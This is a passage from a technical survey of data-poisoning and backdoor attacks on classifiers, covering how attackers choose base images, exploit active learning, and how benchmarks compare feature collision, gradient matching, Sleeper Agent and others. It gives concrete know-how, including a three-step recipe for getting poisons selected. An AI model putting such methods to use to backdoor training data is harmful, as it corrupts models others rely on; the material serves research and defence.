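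Choosing bases also made old triggers competitive with BITE, an attack that optimizes its trigger words and was designed for correctly labelled text. With bases chosen by Minimum, the four old triggers did better on average than BITE on both sets of film reviews for all three victim models compared, but worse on hate speech.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* that clean-label attacks on classifiers of graphs (networks of linked items) also succeed more often when the attacker picks graphs that the model classifies with low confidence or often forgets.

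### Victims who look for hard examples

In active learning, the victim has a large pool of unlabelled examples and pays people to label only those its current model classifies with the least confidence. A hard poison is the kind of example this victim selects. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (Zhi, Wang et al., 2025) presents an attack that exploits this.

A common measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability the model gives each class. With two classes, entropy is 0.69 when the model gives each 50%, and 0.06 when it gives one 99%. The victim in Zhi and colleagues' experiments had a network trained on clean data and wanted to adapt it to blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures that it had misclassified. In each of ten rounds, the victim labelled another 1% of the pool and continued training.

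The attacker knows the victim's current network and proceeds in three steps:

1. Rank the pool by entropy and label pictures from the top until enough of them belong to the base class.
2. Make 100 slightly changed versions of each base, with more noise, blur or brightness, and add the trigger to all of them.
3. Keep the version with the highest entropy, remove the trigger, and repeat from step 2.

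The second and third steps were essential. One test on CIFAR-10 used the trigger from Turner and colleagues, with poisons making up 0.5% of the pool. If the attacker stopped after choosing uncertain bases, a victim who picked samples by entropy took in only 5.8% of the poisons in the first round. After 15 repetitions, the victim took in 80.8%. A victim who picked at random took in 1.2%. With the wave trigger, the figure was 89.4% when the victim used entropy, but only 32.4% when the victim used the margin between the two most likely classes.

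With the wave trigger, the attack's success depended mostly on whether the poisons got into the training set. It succeeded 44% of the time against a victim that selected samples by entropy and 16% against one that selected them at random. When the researchers forced every poison into the first round, it succeeded 46% of the time. With the other trigger, getting the poisons selected was not enough. In a comparison with twice as many poisons, the success rate stayed at about 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes, even when the researchers forced all of them in.

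The attack also depends heavily on knowing the victim's network. When Zhi and colleagues designed the poisons on a network with a different design or different starting weights from the victim's, the victim picked them no more often than random selection would. In the image studies, by contrast, hard bases carried over well from one network to another. A naturally hard picture is probably hard for many networks, while the small changes that raise one network's entropy exploit details of that network.

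### Mislabelled attacks need typical, varied pictures

A mislabelled attack draws its bases from the other classes. In *Diversity Matters*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared ways of choosing them when the attacker can poison only 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 pictures. A rule based on forgetting events helped much less than in clean-label attacks, raising the success rate from 81% to 86% with a patch and from 87% to 88% with an overlay.

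This is probably because the residual is close to 1 for almost any picture with the wrong label. All the candidates are hard to learn, so ranking them by hardness makes little difference.

Yang, Chen and colleagues instead choose a set of pictures that represents the whole pool. If hᵢ is the pretrained feature vector of candidate i, scaled to length 1, a good set S has a small average squared distance between each of the n candidates and the nearest chosen picture:

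> Δ(S) = (1/n) Σᵢ min over s in S of ‖hᵢ − h_s‖².

To get close to the minimum, the attacker uses the k-means algorithm to divide the candidates into as many clusters as there are poisons, then takes the picture nearest the centre of each cluster. Attacks using this rule succeeded 98% of the time with the patch and 96% with the overlay. The rule also had the highest average success rate on the two other datasets tested.

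Both the spread of the set and the typicality of its members contribute. The rule did 11 points better than a random draw with the same number of pictures from each class, and 7 points better than a random pick from each cluster.

Choosing varied pictures that aren't typical can work worse than choosing at random. Another clustering method, k-center, minimises the largest distance from any candidate to its nearest chosen picture, and its success rate was about 51%. Suppose an attacker can pick two pictures from twelve candidates at 0 on a line, twelve at 4 and one at 10. The k-means rule picks one at 0 and one at 4, which leaves the outlier 6 units from the nearest choice. To reduce that largest distance to 4, k-center picks the outlier and a picture from one of the groups of twelve, which leaves the other twelve ordinary pictures without a close representative.

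So isolated pictures seem to hurt mislabelled attacks, even though Nguyen and colleagues seek them out for clean-label ones. The trigger has to work on ordinary airplanes and ships, and a mislabelled attack can train the model on those directly. A clean-label attacker can use only frogs, and has to accept unusual ones to raise the residual.

Whether variety across the set would also help a clean-label attack is still an open question, which Yang, Chen and colleagues leave to future work. The weighting used by Wu and colleagues scores the variety of mistakes on each picture separately, so it could still select 50 frogs that are all odd in the same way. An attacker could combine the two ideas by shortlisting frog pictures that are hard to learn, clustering them and taking one from each cluster.

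### Larger budgets and stronger triggers

If the attacker can poison the entire base class, every rule picks the same pictures and selection gains nothing. Below that point, the gain doesn't always shrink as the budget grows. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, these were the success rates for random bases and for bases picked with a pretrained network that had learned from labels:

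| Trigger | 5% of the class | 10% of the class | 20% of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 31% → 90% | 45% → 92% | 78% → 99% |
| Wave | 50% → 82% | 61% → 85% | 78% → 90% |
| Overlay | 29% → 48% | 38% → 61% | 44% → 68% |

The gain shrinks from 59 to 21 points for the patch and from 31 to 12 for the wave, as both attacks' success rates approach 100%. It rises slightly for the overlay, from 19 to 24, where the success rate still has plenty of room to improve. On a face dataset, where the wave was much weaker, using a pretrained network raised the success rate from 13% to 25% with a fifth of the class poisoned and from 29% to 62% with half of it poisoned, so the gain nearly tripled with the larger budget.

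These results suggest that an attack's success tends to follow an S-shaped curve as poisons become more numerous or more effective, and that better bases move the attack up that curve. They help most in the steep middle. An attack that is far too weak, like the patch on traffic signs, remains weak even with good bases, and one that already succeeds almost every time has little room to improve.

Wu and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, fit the upper part of the curve. With 100 patched poisons, the success rate was 7% for random bases and 59% for often-forgotten ones. With 250 poisons, half of the base class, the rates were 51% and 80%. The differences between the selection rules also narrowed. Choosing bases by forgetting events beat choosing them by loss by 42 percentage points with 100 poisons and by 9 with 250, where choosing by gradient size did slightly better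 than either.

Stronger triggers, like larger budgets, should reduce the benefit of choosing hard bases. Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying the size of the overlay while keeping 500 poisons, and the benefit did shrink as the overlay grew. A 20 by 20 pixel overlay succeeded 18% of the time on random bases and 67% on often-forgotten ones, while an overlay covering the full 32 by 32 pixels succeeded 53% and 71% of the time. But strengthening the patch by changing its colours barely reduced the benefit. Hard bases raised the success rate from 20% to 70% with the original patch and from 39% to 86% with the stronger one.

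An attacker with a strong trigger can also use good bases to need fewer poisons. Wu and colleagues combined their selection rule with Narcissus and report a 96% success rate on CIFAR-10 after altering just two images. It is unclear how much of this is due to the selection rule, because the main text gives no rate for two randomly chosen frog images. With only two poisons, though, a single easy-to-learn frog image would make up half of the poisoned set.

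## How the target and the pair of classes affect success

Most tests of triggerless attacks change the target, the classes and the bases together, so a difference that seems to come from the bases may come from the target or the classes instead.

### What an average rate hides

Xu and colleagues measured an average success rate of 79% for gradient matching, but the rate varied widely between combinations of target and wanted label. They tried to make networks give each of the first 100 airplanes in CIFAR-10's test set each of the nine other labels, using a poison budget of 1%, and trained eight ResNet-18 networks for each combination. All eight networks gave the target the wanted label in 58.67% of the combinations, while at most three did in 17.44%.

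These shares imply a standard deviation of roughly 30 percentage points between combinations. Suppose a researcher tries random bases on ten combinations and carefully chosen bases on ten others. Even if the two kinds are equally good, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 30 × √(2/10), or about 13 points, so a gain of 10 or 15 points could easily be luck.

Some of this spread may come from the bases, since gradient matching normally draws them at random. But when Huang and colleagues used MetaPoison to attack 20 airplane images with poisons made from the same frog images, the success rate still varied widely from one airplane to the next. They concluded that success depends more on the individual target than on the pair of classes.

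### Steady and unsteady targets

Clean training alone gives some indication of which targets are easy. Xu and colleagues train many networks without any poisons and record how often they classify the target correctly along the way. With M networks and N epochs each, the ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is

> EPA = (1/MN) Σₘ Σₙ cₘₙ,
>
> where cₘₙ is 1 if network m classifies the target correctly after epoch n, and 0 if it doesn't.

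The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 networks and 40 epochs, which gives 4,000 predictions per target. For one picture of a car, about 3,995 of these predictions were correct, and attacks on it succeeded 22% of the time. For a second car, 2,710 were correct, and attacks succeeded 90% of the time. For a third, only 110 were correct, and attacks almost always succeeded.

A picture whose predicted label keeps changing during training probably lies near a decision boundary, so a small change in the weights is enough to change its label. Attackers look for hard bases by counting forgetting events, which measures much the same instability in training pictures. Pictures that are hard to classify are easy to attack as targets and, at least in trigger attacks, make strong poisons when used as bases.

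To test the measure, Xu and colleagues took the 50 steadiest and 50 least steady test pictures in each of the ten classes. They attacked each picture with all nine wrong labels, which meant training 72,000 victim networks. For airplanes, the success rate was 47.28% on steady targets and 93.83% on unsteady ones. Each figure is an average over 50 targets and nine base classes, so the effects of unusually good or bad bases should largely cancel out.

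Very little of the gap comes from attacks that count as successes even though the poison did nothing. A clean network often misclassifies an unsteady target, and sometimes it happens to give the label the attacker wants. The researchers removed 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations from a later analysis for this reason. If airplanes accounted for a tenth of these, all among the unsteady targets and all counted as successes, the other unsteady combinations would still have succeeded about 92% of the time.

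Their test with a frozen feature extractor avoids the problem, because it includes only targets that every clean network classified correctly at the end of training:

| Targets | Feature collision | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1.2% | 49.8% |
| Unsteady | 28.4% | 94.7% |

Bullseye Polytope is far stronger than feature collision on either kind of target. But its success rate differs by 45 percentage points between steady and unsteady targets, so two studies could report very different results for the same attack.

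An attack with a low average success rate can still work well on a few targets. Against VGG-13 networks trained from scratch, Bullseye Polytope never succeeded on steady targets and hardly ever on middling ones, but it succeeded on unsteady ones 69% of the time with one label and 66% with another. These two rates add up to more than 100%, so clean networks can't have given the same targets both labels that often, and at least some of the successes were caused by the poisoning.

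#### Larger and smaller budgets

With a large budget, almost any dog is an easy target for gradient matching, and the differences appear only as the budget shrinks:

| Target dogs | 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.75% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 26% | 59% | 74% | 96% | 96% |
| Unsteady | 66% | 95% | 96% | 100% | 99% |

More poisons don't always make up for a difficult target. In another test by Xu and colleagues, with ten targets of each kind, attacks on steady targets succeeded 64% of the time at a budget of 1%, 78% at 2% and 73% at 5%, or 2,500 pictures. Attacks on unsteady targets succeeded 70% of the time with only 50 poisons.

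#### Why final confidence is a poor guide

Measuring difficulty by a fully trained network's confidence in the target's true label would take much less computation, but it fails when the network ends up confident about everything. Xu and colleagues compared two groups of airplanes that the attacker wanted labelled "bird". The first had an average EPA of 0.996 and a final confidence of 99.85%, and attacks succeeded 47% of the time. The second had a lower EPA, 0.925, and a higher final confidence, 99.99%, yet attacks succeeded 91% of the time. The networks had learned the second group less steadily, but their final confidence didn't reflect this.

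The researchers deliberately chose a second group with high confidence, so the test doesn't rule out low confidence as a sign of an easy target. An older experiment suggests that it is one. Shafahi and colleagues picked the 50 airplanes that their network classified correctly but with the least confidence, and attacked each with 50 poisoned frogs. The attack succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 53% for randomly chosen airplanes. They say this is to be expected, because targets close to the boundary need less of a change and the boundary can move more freely around an unusual picture, which has few training pictures nearby. But the evidence is thin, because the difference of 17 points is only about one and a half times its standard error, with 50 attempts in one group and apparently 30 in the other.

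#### Where steadiness stops predicting success

EPA is much better at identifying extreme targets than at ranking ordinary ones. Over 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with gradient matching's success rate was only −0.144, so it accounted for about 2% of the variation. For Bullseye Polytope, the correlation was −0.511, so it accounted for about 26%. The main comparison used only the 50 steadiest and 50 least steady airplanes, a tenth of those in the test set.

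On Tiny ImageNet the pattern broke down. Xu and colleagues attacked targets from one class with two different labels, altering 50 of 100,000 training pictures:

| Targets | Gradient matching, first label | Gradient matching, second label | Bullseye Polytope, first label | Bullseye Polytope, second label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 66% | 78% | 72% | 59% |
| Middling | 84% | 94% | 63% | 69% |
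| Unsteady | 25% | 53% | 34% | 75% |

For gradient matching, the unsteady targets were now the hardest to attack. The researchers attribute this to underfitting, since the dataset has only 500 training pictures per class and predictions during training are noisy. They also used just eight clean networks to compute EPA. The number of classes may matter too, because an unsteady target among 200 classes may be close to several wrong ones, and the attacker's label then has to score higher than all of them.

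### Some labels are easier to induce than others

The attack's success rate depends on which label the attacker wants, although EPA does not. Xu and colleagues found that the success rate ranged from 57% for the hardest label to induce to 74% for the easiest when the targets were airplanes, from 60% to 84% for birds, and from 67% to 93% for ships. For cats, even the hardest label worked 92% of the time, which is consistent with clean networks often misclassifying cats.

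Changing the label the attacker wants the target to receive also changes the class the base samples come from. If it is easy to get a ship misclassified as a truck, the ship may look like a truck, or trucks may make good bases whatever the target. Comparing success rates across labels therefore can't separate the effect of the target from the effect of the bases.

Two measures in the same paper come closer to isolating the target's part, because they depend on the wanted label but not on any particular bases. The first is the poisoning distance δ. If w is the weights of a clean network and g the gradient of its loss on the target with the wanted label,

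> δ = the smallest η > 0 for which the weights w − ηg give the target the wanted label.

Finding this by trying larger and smaller steps takes about 1.3 seconds for all nine labels. Computing EPA requires training many networks, whereas δ needs only one that is already trained.

The second measure, τ, is a lower bound on the poison budget and comes from a 2023 theorem by Lu, Kamath and Yu. Let w̃ be the weights after the step that δ describes. Training on the poisoned data can settle at w̃ only if the gradients of the clean pictures and the poisons cancel out there. No single poison can contribute more than a fixed amount κ along w̃, whatever it looks like, and κ depends only on the number of classes. If h is the average gradient of the clean data at w̃, the budget must therefore be at least

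> τ = w̃·h / κ, or 0 if this is negative.

Average values of τ ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, well below the 1% budget with which many attacks failed. Attacks can fail with budgets above τ because the bound is only a necessary condition for success and covers every possible poison, including ones that no clean-label attacker could make.

For eight of the ten target classes, δ was larger for the hardest label than for the easiest, as it should be. The same was true of τ, but for a different set of eight. Both measures ordered the two labels incorrectly for horses, even though success for that class ranged from 69% to 87%. Among targets with similar EPA, δ and τ still separated harder cases from easier ones. They are useful for sorting many combinations by difficulty, though unreliable for any single combination.

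#### All the pairs in CIFAR-10

Huang and colleagues tested MetaPoison on every pair of classes. They attacked five targets per pair and trained two networks on each set of poisons. To save computation, they trained on only a tenth of CIFAR-10, with a poison budget of 10%.

The attacker used about 500 poisons in a training set with about 500 pictures per class, which meant altering practically the whole base class and left no choice of bases. The results still differed between pairs of classes, although every pair could be attacked successfully. Frogs were the easiest targets and trucks the hardest. Trucks were also the weakest base class, while cars, cats, deer, frogs and horses tied for the strongest. The pairs that earlier papers had made standard, frogs against airplanes and dogs against birds, were about average in difficulty.

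The ranking of individual pairs is uncertain because the result for each pair is based on ten networks and five targets. The ranking also doesn't fully hold for gradient matching. In the later experiments by Xu and colleagues, trucks were easier targets than airplanes, birds or ships.

#### Pairs of classes in trigger attacks

A trigger attack has no single target, but the classes still matter. Souri and colleagues draw the base class and source class at random for each run of Sleeper Agent. In a test with 24 runs, the average success rate was 82% with a standard error of 5.8 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 28 points between runs. That is roughly as much as they gained by choosing bases with large gradients. They note that most runs in a related test exceeded 95%, so a minority of difficult runs brings the average down.

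The benefit of good bases can depend on the class as well. Nguyen and colleagues poisoned a tenth of one traffic-sign class at a time with the wave trigger, using either random bases or unusual ones picked with a pretrained network:

| Pictures in the base class | Random bases | Chosen bases | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 48.1% | 57.1% | 9 points |
| 900 | 43.9% | 44.7% | 1 point |
| 300 | 1.7% | 24.4% | 23 points |
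| 150 | 16.3% | 27.8% | 11 points |

Choosing bases would have seemed pointless if only the second class had been tested, and essential if only the third had been. The number of poisons fell from 150 to 15 as the classes got smaller, so class size and poison count could both have contributed to the difference.

### What a fair test of bases requires

To measure the effect of the bases, a researcher has to keep the target, the base class, the budget, the perturbation bound and the method of making the poisons the same for every set of bases. Huang and colleagues found that 500 dog images made stronger poisons when the researchers altered them together with 4,500 other dog images and then discarded the others. The bases and the target were the same in both cases, so a researcher who ignored the method could wrongly attribute the difference to the bases.

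Random variation in the victim's training is a larger problem. In another MetaPoison experiment, the researchers made six sets of poisons from the same 500 dog images against the same bird, changing only the random seed, and trained 300 networks on each set. The six sets were almost equally strong, but about half of the networks trained on each set misclassified the bird. With eight victims and a true success rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of 18 percentage points.

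Training more victim networks on the same poisons reduces the noise in the measured success rate but doesn't replace testing more targets. Geiping and colleagues report a success rate of 32.5%, with a standard error of 12.3 points, for one version of gradient matching tested on ten targets with eight victim networks each. If the 80 networks were independent trials, the standard error would be only 5.2 points.

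A workable design for a triggerless attack could look like this:

1. Choose 20 targets from several classes, some steady and some unsteady, and fix one base class for each.
2. For each target, draw five sets of bases at random and pick five with the rule under test, using a different surrogate each time so that the sets vary.
3. Turn all ten sets into poisons with the same attack, surrogate, bound and budget.
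4. Train eight victims on each set, using the same eight random seeds throughout.
5. For each target, subtract the average result with random bases from the average with chosen ones, and compute the standard error from the 20 differences.

The target's own difficulty raises or lowers both averages in the last step, so most of its effect cancels in the difference between them. If the differences vary by 20 points from target to target, their average has a standard error of about 4.5 points. Reusing the seeds may remove a little more noise, although initially identical networks soon diverge when trained on different data. The test requires training 1,600 victim networks, a small fraction of the 72,000 that Xu and colleagues trained.

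Testing a rule for choosing base samples requires a poisoning budget at which the attack's success rate can still improve. Against steady dogs, for example, a good rule could make a clear difference at a budget of 0.25% but hardly at 1%. For a trigger attack, the test uses pairs of base and source classes instead of the 20 targets.

#### Which published comparisons come close

Peery's thesis on vision transformers meets the most important conditions, but it covers only four targets and usually uses one set of bases for each rule and target.

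Nguyen and colleagues hold the base class, trigger and budget fixed. Their trigger has to work on pictures from every other class, so there is no source class to choose. However, all their main CIFAR-10 results use airplanes as the base class. In their test with Narcissus, they average three attacks for each rule for selecting bases (easy, random and hard). The gap between 13% and 90% is too wide to be due to chance across three runs, but it may not be typical of other classes.

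The Sleeper Agent ablation fixes the budget, bound and network design and averages over random pairs of classes. Souri and colleagues say they used the same pairs when comparing their attack with older ones, but don't say so for the ablation. Different pairs could change the results. Against VGG11, the same attack with the same budget and bound scored 75% in their main experiment and 87% in the comparison with older attacks, perhaps because the pairs differed. A 12-point difference is too small to explain the 26 to 30 points they gained by choosing bases, but a 10-point gain would have been impossible to distinguish from a lucky draw of classes.

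## The attack families compared under the same conditions

Comparing attacks is as hard as comparing bases, because the papers that introduced the attacks differ in almost every detail of their experiments. Schwarzschild and colleagues built their benchmark to remove those differences. They released it in 2020 and published it in 2021, and researchers still use it.

### Why the original rates can't be ranked

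Schwarzschild and colleagues first re-created one original experiment for each of four attacks on CIFAR-10. They ran 100 trials per attack. Each trial used one of ten networks and a random target, base class and set of bases. The label-consistent attack, by Turner and colleagues, adds a visible patch to adversarially altered bases. Hidden Trigger, by Saha and colleagues, is the backdoor version of feature collision.

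| Attack | Victim's training | Network | Poisons | Bound | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | fine-tuning | small AlexNet | 50 | none | 92% |
| Convex Polytope | frozen extractor | ResNet-18 | 5 | 25.5/255 | 88% |
| Label-consistent | from scratch | narrow ResNet | 500 | 16/255 | 86% |
| Hidden Trigger | frozen extractor | another AlexNet | 800 | 16/255 | 69% |

The figures in the last column can't be used to rank the attacks, because feature collision, which comes first, is the only one without a fixed limit on pixel changes, and its poisons carried a 30% overlay of the target. Its 92% is also well above the 53% to 60% that Shafahi and colleagues originally reported. One possible reason is that the victim models in the re-creation were fine-tuned at a very low learning rate, which gave their features less chance to shift.

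The optimizers differed as well. The original tests of feature collision and Convex Polytope used victims trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Most people train image networks with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

Three of the four experiments were called "transfer learning", which ordinarily means adapting a network to data it has not seen. In the re-creations, however, the victim's network had already trained on clean copies of the pictures that were later poisoned. For feature collision, this amounts to assuming that the attacker can tamper with the dataset only during the last few passes of training.

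### Changing one condition at a time

Schwarzschild and colleagues then changed one part of each set-up and left the rest alone:

| Change | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent | Hidden Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| SGD, with data normalisation and augmentation | 51% | 12% or 19% | 1% | 11% |
| Bound of 8/255 | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (no change) | 80% | 18% |
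| Extractor trained on CIFAR-100 | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's design unknown | 4% | 16% | 86% (no change) | 2% |

No attack held up under every change. According to the paper's main text, SGD and ordinary data augmentation together cut the success rate of feature collision to 51.00% and that of Convex Polytope to 19.09%. The appendix gives 12% for Convex Polytope under these conditions and 37% with Adam. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that SGD makes networks much harder to poison. Their figures support this for Convex Polytope but not for feature collision, which succeeded 42% of the time with Adam and 51% with SGD. Feature collision's drop from 92% must therefore come mainly from the normalisation and augmentation.

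The label-consistent attack probably dropped to 1% because its patch sat in only one corner of the picture. The test left out the four-corner version that Turner and colleagues designed to withstand augmentation.

The tight bound weakened feature collision most, cutting its success rate to 7%. This is probably because a limit of 8 steps leaves almost no room for the overlay, which the attack needs when victims fine-tune. Convex Polytope, which never used an overlay, lost only 8 points.

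Triggerless poisons also depended heavily on the exact target image. When the researchers flipped that image horizontally at test time, feature collision's success rate fell to 7% and Convex Polytope's to 40%. The choice of classes mattered less than they suggest when they write that success rates "change dramatically" with random pairs. Feature collision succeeded 80% of the time on its original pair of classes and 92% on random pairs, and Convex Polytope's rates differed by only 5 percentage points.

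Dataset size can reverse the ranking of the attacks, even when the attacker always poisons 1% of the pictures. With 5 poisons among 500 pictures, Convex Polytope succeeded every time, feature collision 46% of the time, Hidden Trigger 26% and the label-consistent attack 6%. With 500 poisons among 50,000 pictures, the label-consistent attack had the highest success rate, at 92%, and Convex Polytope the lowest, at 26%.

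### Results on the benchmark

In the benchmark, every attack must keep its perturbations within 8/255, and all attacks get the same random draws of targets, base classes and bases. The victims train with SGD and data augmentation. In the frozen-extractor tests, the extractor is pretrained on CIFAR-100 for attacks on CIFAR-10, and on the half of the classes not used in the attack for Tiny ImageNet. The attacker has one network, and the victim uses either that same extractor or one with a different architecture.

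A backdoor trial tests one target picture with the trigger added, so success rates for backdoors and triggerless attacks are on the same scale here. These are the final results:

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unknown extractor | CIFAR-10, from scratch | Tiny ImageNet, known extractor | Tiny ImageNet, unknown extractor | Tiny ImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
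| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |
| Label-consistent | 5% | 6.5% | 1% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden Trigger | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Bullseye Polytope is clearly the strongest attack when the attacker knows the extractor. Gradient matching is the only attack that works against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. Its success rate averages 26% over three network designs, with 45% against ResNet-18, the design the attacker had access to, and much lower rates against the other two. For MobileNetV2, the benchmark reports 25%, while Geiping and colleagues report 36%. On Tiny ImageNet, Bullseye Polytope's success rate is 12 points higher than gradient matching's,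 but with 25 trials each, the standard error of that difference is about 14 points.

None of the attacks succeeds often against an unknown extractor. The victims in the CIFAR-10 version classify 75% to 80% of clean pictures correctly, so even without poisoning they would give a random target any particular wrong label 2% to 3% of the time. The attacks' success rates of 7% to 10% are not far above that.

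Some of the smaller numbers are unreliable. A second table in the paper's appendix gives 16% instead of 22% for feature collision with a known extractor, 24% instead of 33% for Convex Polytope, and 2% instead of 10% for Hidden Trigger. The lower figures are more consistent with the paper's own results at slightly smaller and larger dataset sizes. Hidden Trigger's results on the three networks trained from scratch (0%, 4% and 1%) average 1.7%, not 2.7%. The public leaderboard by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues lists 32% for feature collision against an unknown extractor on Tiny ImageNet, probably a misprint for 2%. None of this affects the leads of Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching.

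Whether feature collision or Convex Polytope does better depends on the number of poisons. Convex Polytope leads with 25 poisons, the two are level with 50, and feature collision leads by 59% to 38% with 100. Feature collision also leads by 93% to 49% with 250, but using that many poisons means altering the entire base class. Zhu and colleagues had concluded that Convex Polytope was stronger after comparing it, under a fixed bound, with a version of feature collision that had only a pixel penalty.

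Feature collision and Convex Polytope both worked better against unknown feature extractors when the attacker made the poisons on several network designs at once. With 250 poisons, feature collision's success rate rose from 17% to 69% and Convex Polytope's from 5% to 37%. The standard benchmark gives the attacker only one network, so it understates what an attacker with several could do.

The benchmark's poison budget is generous, though, because its 25 poisons make up a tenth of the base class. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class name, the most common source website supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results, depending on the class.

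### Backdoors against networks trained from scratch

Souri and colleagues published Sleeper Agent after the benchmark and ran their own comparison with the two older backdoors. They gave all three attacks the same random pairs of classes, a budget of 1% and a bound of 16/255. They trained CIFAR-10 networks from scratch and tested each on 1,000 patched pictures from the source class. Sleeper Agent succeeded 80.47% of the time on average, compared with 4.09% for Hidden Trigger and 3.66% for the label-consistent attack. Its lowest rate on any of the three network designs was 76%.

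The older attacks were at a disadvantage. Saha and colleagues designed Hidden Trigger for frozen extractors, and the label-consistent attack normally relies on a clearly visible patch, which Souri and colleagues had to fade to fit the bound. Sleeper Agent also chooses its bases by gradient size, which added about 26 points in their ablation, but it would have been far ahead even without that choice.

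The 80% isn't directly comparable to gradient matching's 26% on the benchmark, where the bound is half as large and the attacker often assumes the wrong network architecture. When the bound was 8/255 and both attacker and victim used a ResNet-18, Sleeper Agent reached 37% and gradient matching 45%, though the two rates still measure different things.

### Comparisons from 2026

The leaderboard still lists only the original six attacks, but two groups have recently used the benchmark's code or protocol. Han and colleagues ran 20 trials per setting with 500 poisons each. Against ResNet-18s trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded in 75% of trials at a bound of 8/255, 95% at 16/255 and 100% at 22/255. The 8/255 result is 30 percentage points above the benchmark's for the same network, bound and number of poisons. With a standard error of about 11 points, chance is unlikely to explain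 the gap, so details of the training or the attack probably still affect success rates under a shared protocol.

With a frozen extractor, Han and colleagues' 15% for feature collision is close to the 18% that Schwarzschild and colleagues measured with the same number of poisons. However, Han and colleagues' networks classified about 95% of clean pictures correctly, compared with 80% for the benchmark's ResNet-18. A larger training set may explain some of that difference, but the extractor had probably already been trained on CIFAR-10. If so, "transfer learning" has another meaning here.

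Xu and colleagues used the benchmark's attacks to study differences between targets, running gradient matching and Bullseye Polytope on the same targets with victims trained from scratch. With steady, middling and unsteady targets weighted equally, gradient matching succeeded an average of 68% of the time against VGG-13 on CIFAR-10, and Bullseye Polytope 23%. On Tiny ImageNet, the averages were 67% and 62%. In the benchmark, too, gradient matching is well ahead on CIFAR-10 and the two attacks are about level on Tiny ImageNet.

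Bullseye Polytope does much better on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. This may be because networks learn Tiny ImageNet less well, so more targets lie close to a decision boundary. The benchmark's attacker also alters half of the base class on Tiny ImageNet and only a tenth on CIFAR-10, but this is a less likely reason, because Xu and colleagues altered only a tenth on Tiny ImageNet and still saw a high success rate.

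The comparison leaves out Convex Polytope because each attack took over an hour on a fast graphics processor, while Bullseye Polytope took 100 seconds and feature collision took 40.

The widest recent comparison of backdoor attacks is by Yang and colleagues, who designed the checkerboard trigger. They don't use the benchmark, but they hold the victim, perturbation bound and poison budget fixed. With 20 poisons and a bound of 10/255 on CIFAR-10, Sleeper Agent succeeded 0.7% of the time, the label-consistent attack 0.6% and the wave trigger 0.4%. The best competing attack with a bounded perturbation succeeded 10% of the time, compared with 96% for the checkerboard. The checkerboard also succeeded 79% to 85% of the time when victims fine-tuned all layers of pretrained networks on 100 ImageNet classes.

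These near-zero rates were measured with a very small budget. At the same bound but with 500 poisons, Souri and colleagues measured 56% for Sleeper Agent. Han and colleagues measured 91% for Narcissus with its default settings and 500 poisons, though it also scored below 1% in the comparison. The dataset matters too, since Sleeper Agent reached 36% with only 20 poisons on a collection of faces.

### What random bases hide

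The benchmark draws random bases, a new target and a new pair of classes for every trial, then averages the results. It therefore can't measure how much better an attack would do with well-chosen bases, or whether the attacks would then rank differently.

A researcher could still use its published list of draws, keeping the 100 targets and base classes, replacing only the bases with ones picked by a rule, and rerunning an attack. Gradient matching against ResNet-18 would be a good candidate because its 45% success rate leaves plenty of room to improve, whereas Bullseye Polytope with a known extractor already succeeds 85% to 100% of the time. For gradient matching, if the two sets of 100 trials are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points, so the test could detect a gain of 20 points but probably not one of 10.

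The evidence on base selection so far comes from separate experiments with different budgets, bounds and victims, so the gains in the table below can't be ranked against each other. The requirements for bases rest partly on the theory of how each attack works. "Generated" marks tests in which the attacker took bases from a diffusion model and also discarded weak poisons.

| Attack | Where it works | What it needs from a base | Measured gain from choosing bases |
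|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | known frozen extractor; fine-tuning with an overlay | features near the target's, or easy to move there | not measured for existing pictures; generated: 10% → 30% |
| Convex Polytope | known frozen extractor; fine-tuning if it matches several layers | features that surround the target as a set | not measured |
| Bullseye Polytope | as Convex Polytope; sometimes from scratch | features whose average can reach the target's | not measured for existing pictures; generated: 20% → 60% |
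| MetaPoison | fine-tuning and from scratch | a large gradient that small pixel changes can turn | not measured |
| Gradient matching | fine-tuning and from scratch | a gradient already close to the attacker's, or easy to turn | 6 of 12 → 12 of 12 attacks in a small test; generated: 20% → 70% |
| Label-consistent | from scratch | content that adversarial changes can make hard to recognise | not measured |
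| Patch, overlay or wave | from scratch | a picture that is hard to learn | patch 45% → 92%, overlay 38% → 61%, wave 61% → 85% |
| Narcissus | from scratch, with a stronger trigger at test time | a picture that is hard to learn | 56% → 90% with 25 poisons |
| Checkerboard | fine-tuning and from scratch | little, since random bases usually suffice | not measured |
| Hidden Trigger | known frozen extractor | features near those of triggered pictures, or easy to move there | not measured |
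| Sleeper Agent | from scratch | a large gradient and the label the attacker wants | 59% → 85% |

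## Defences and how they fare against well-chosen bases

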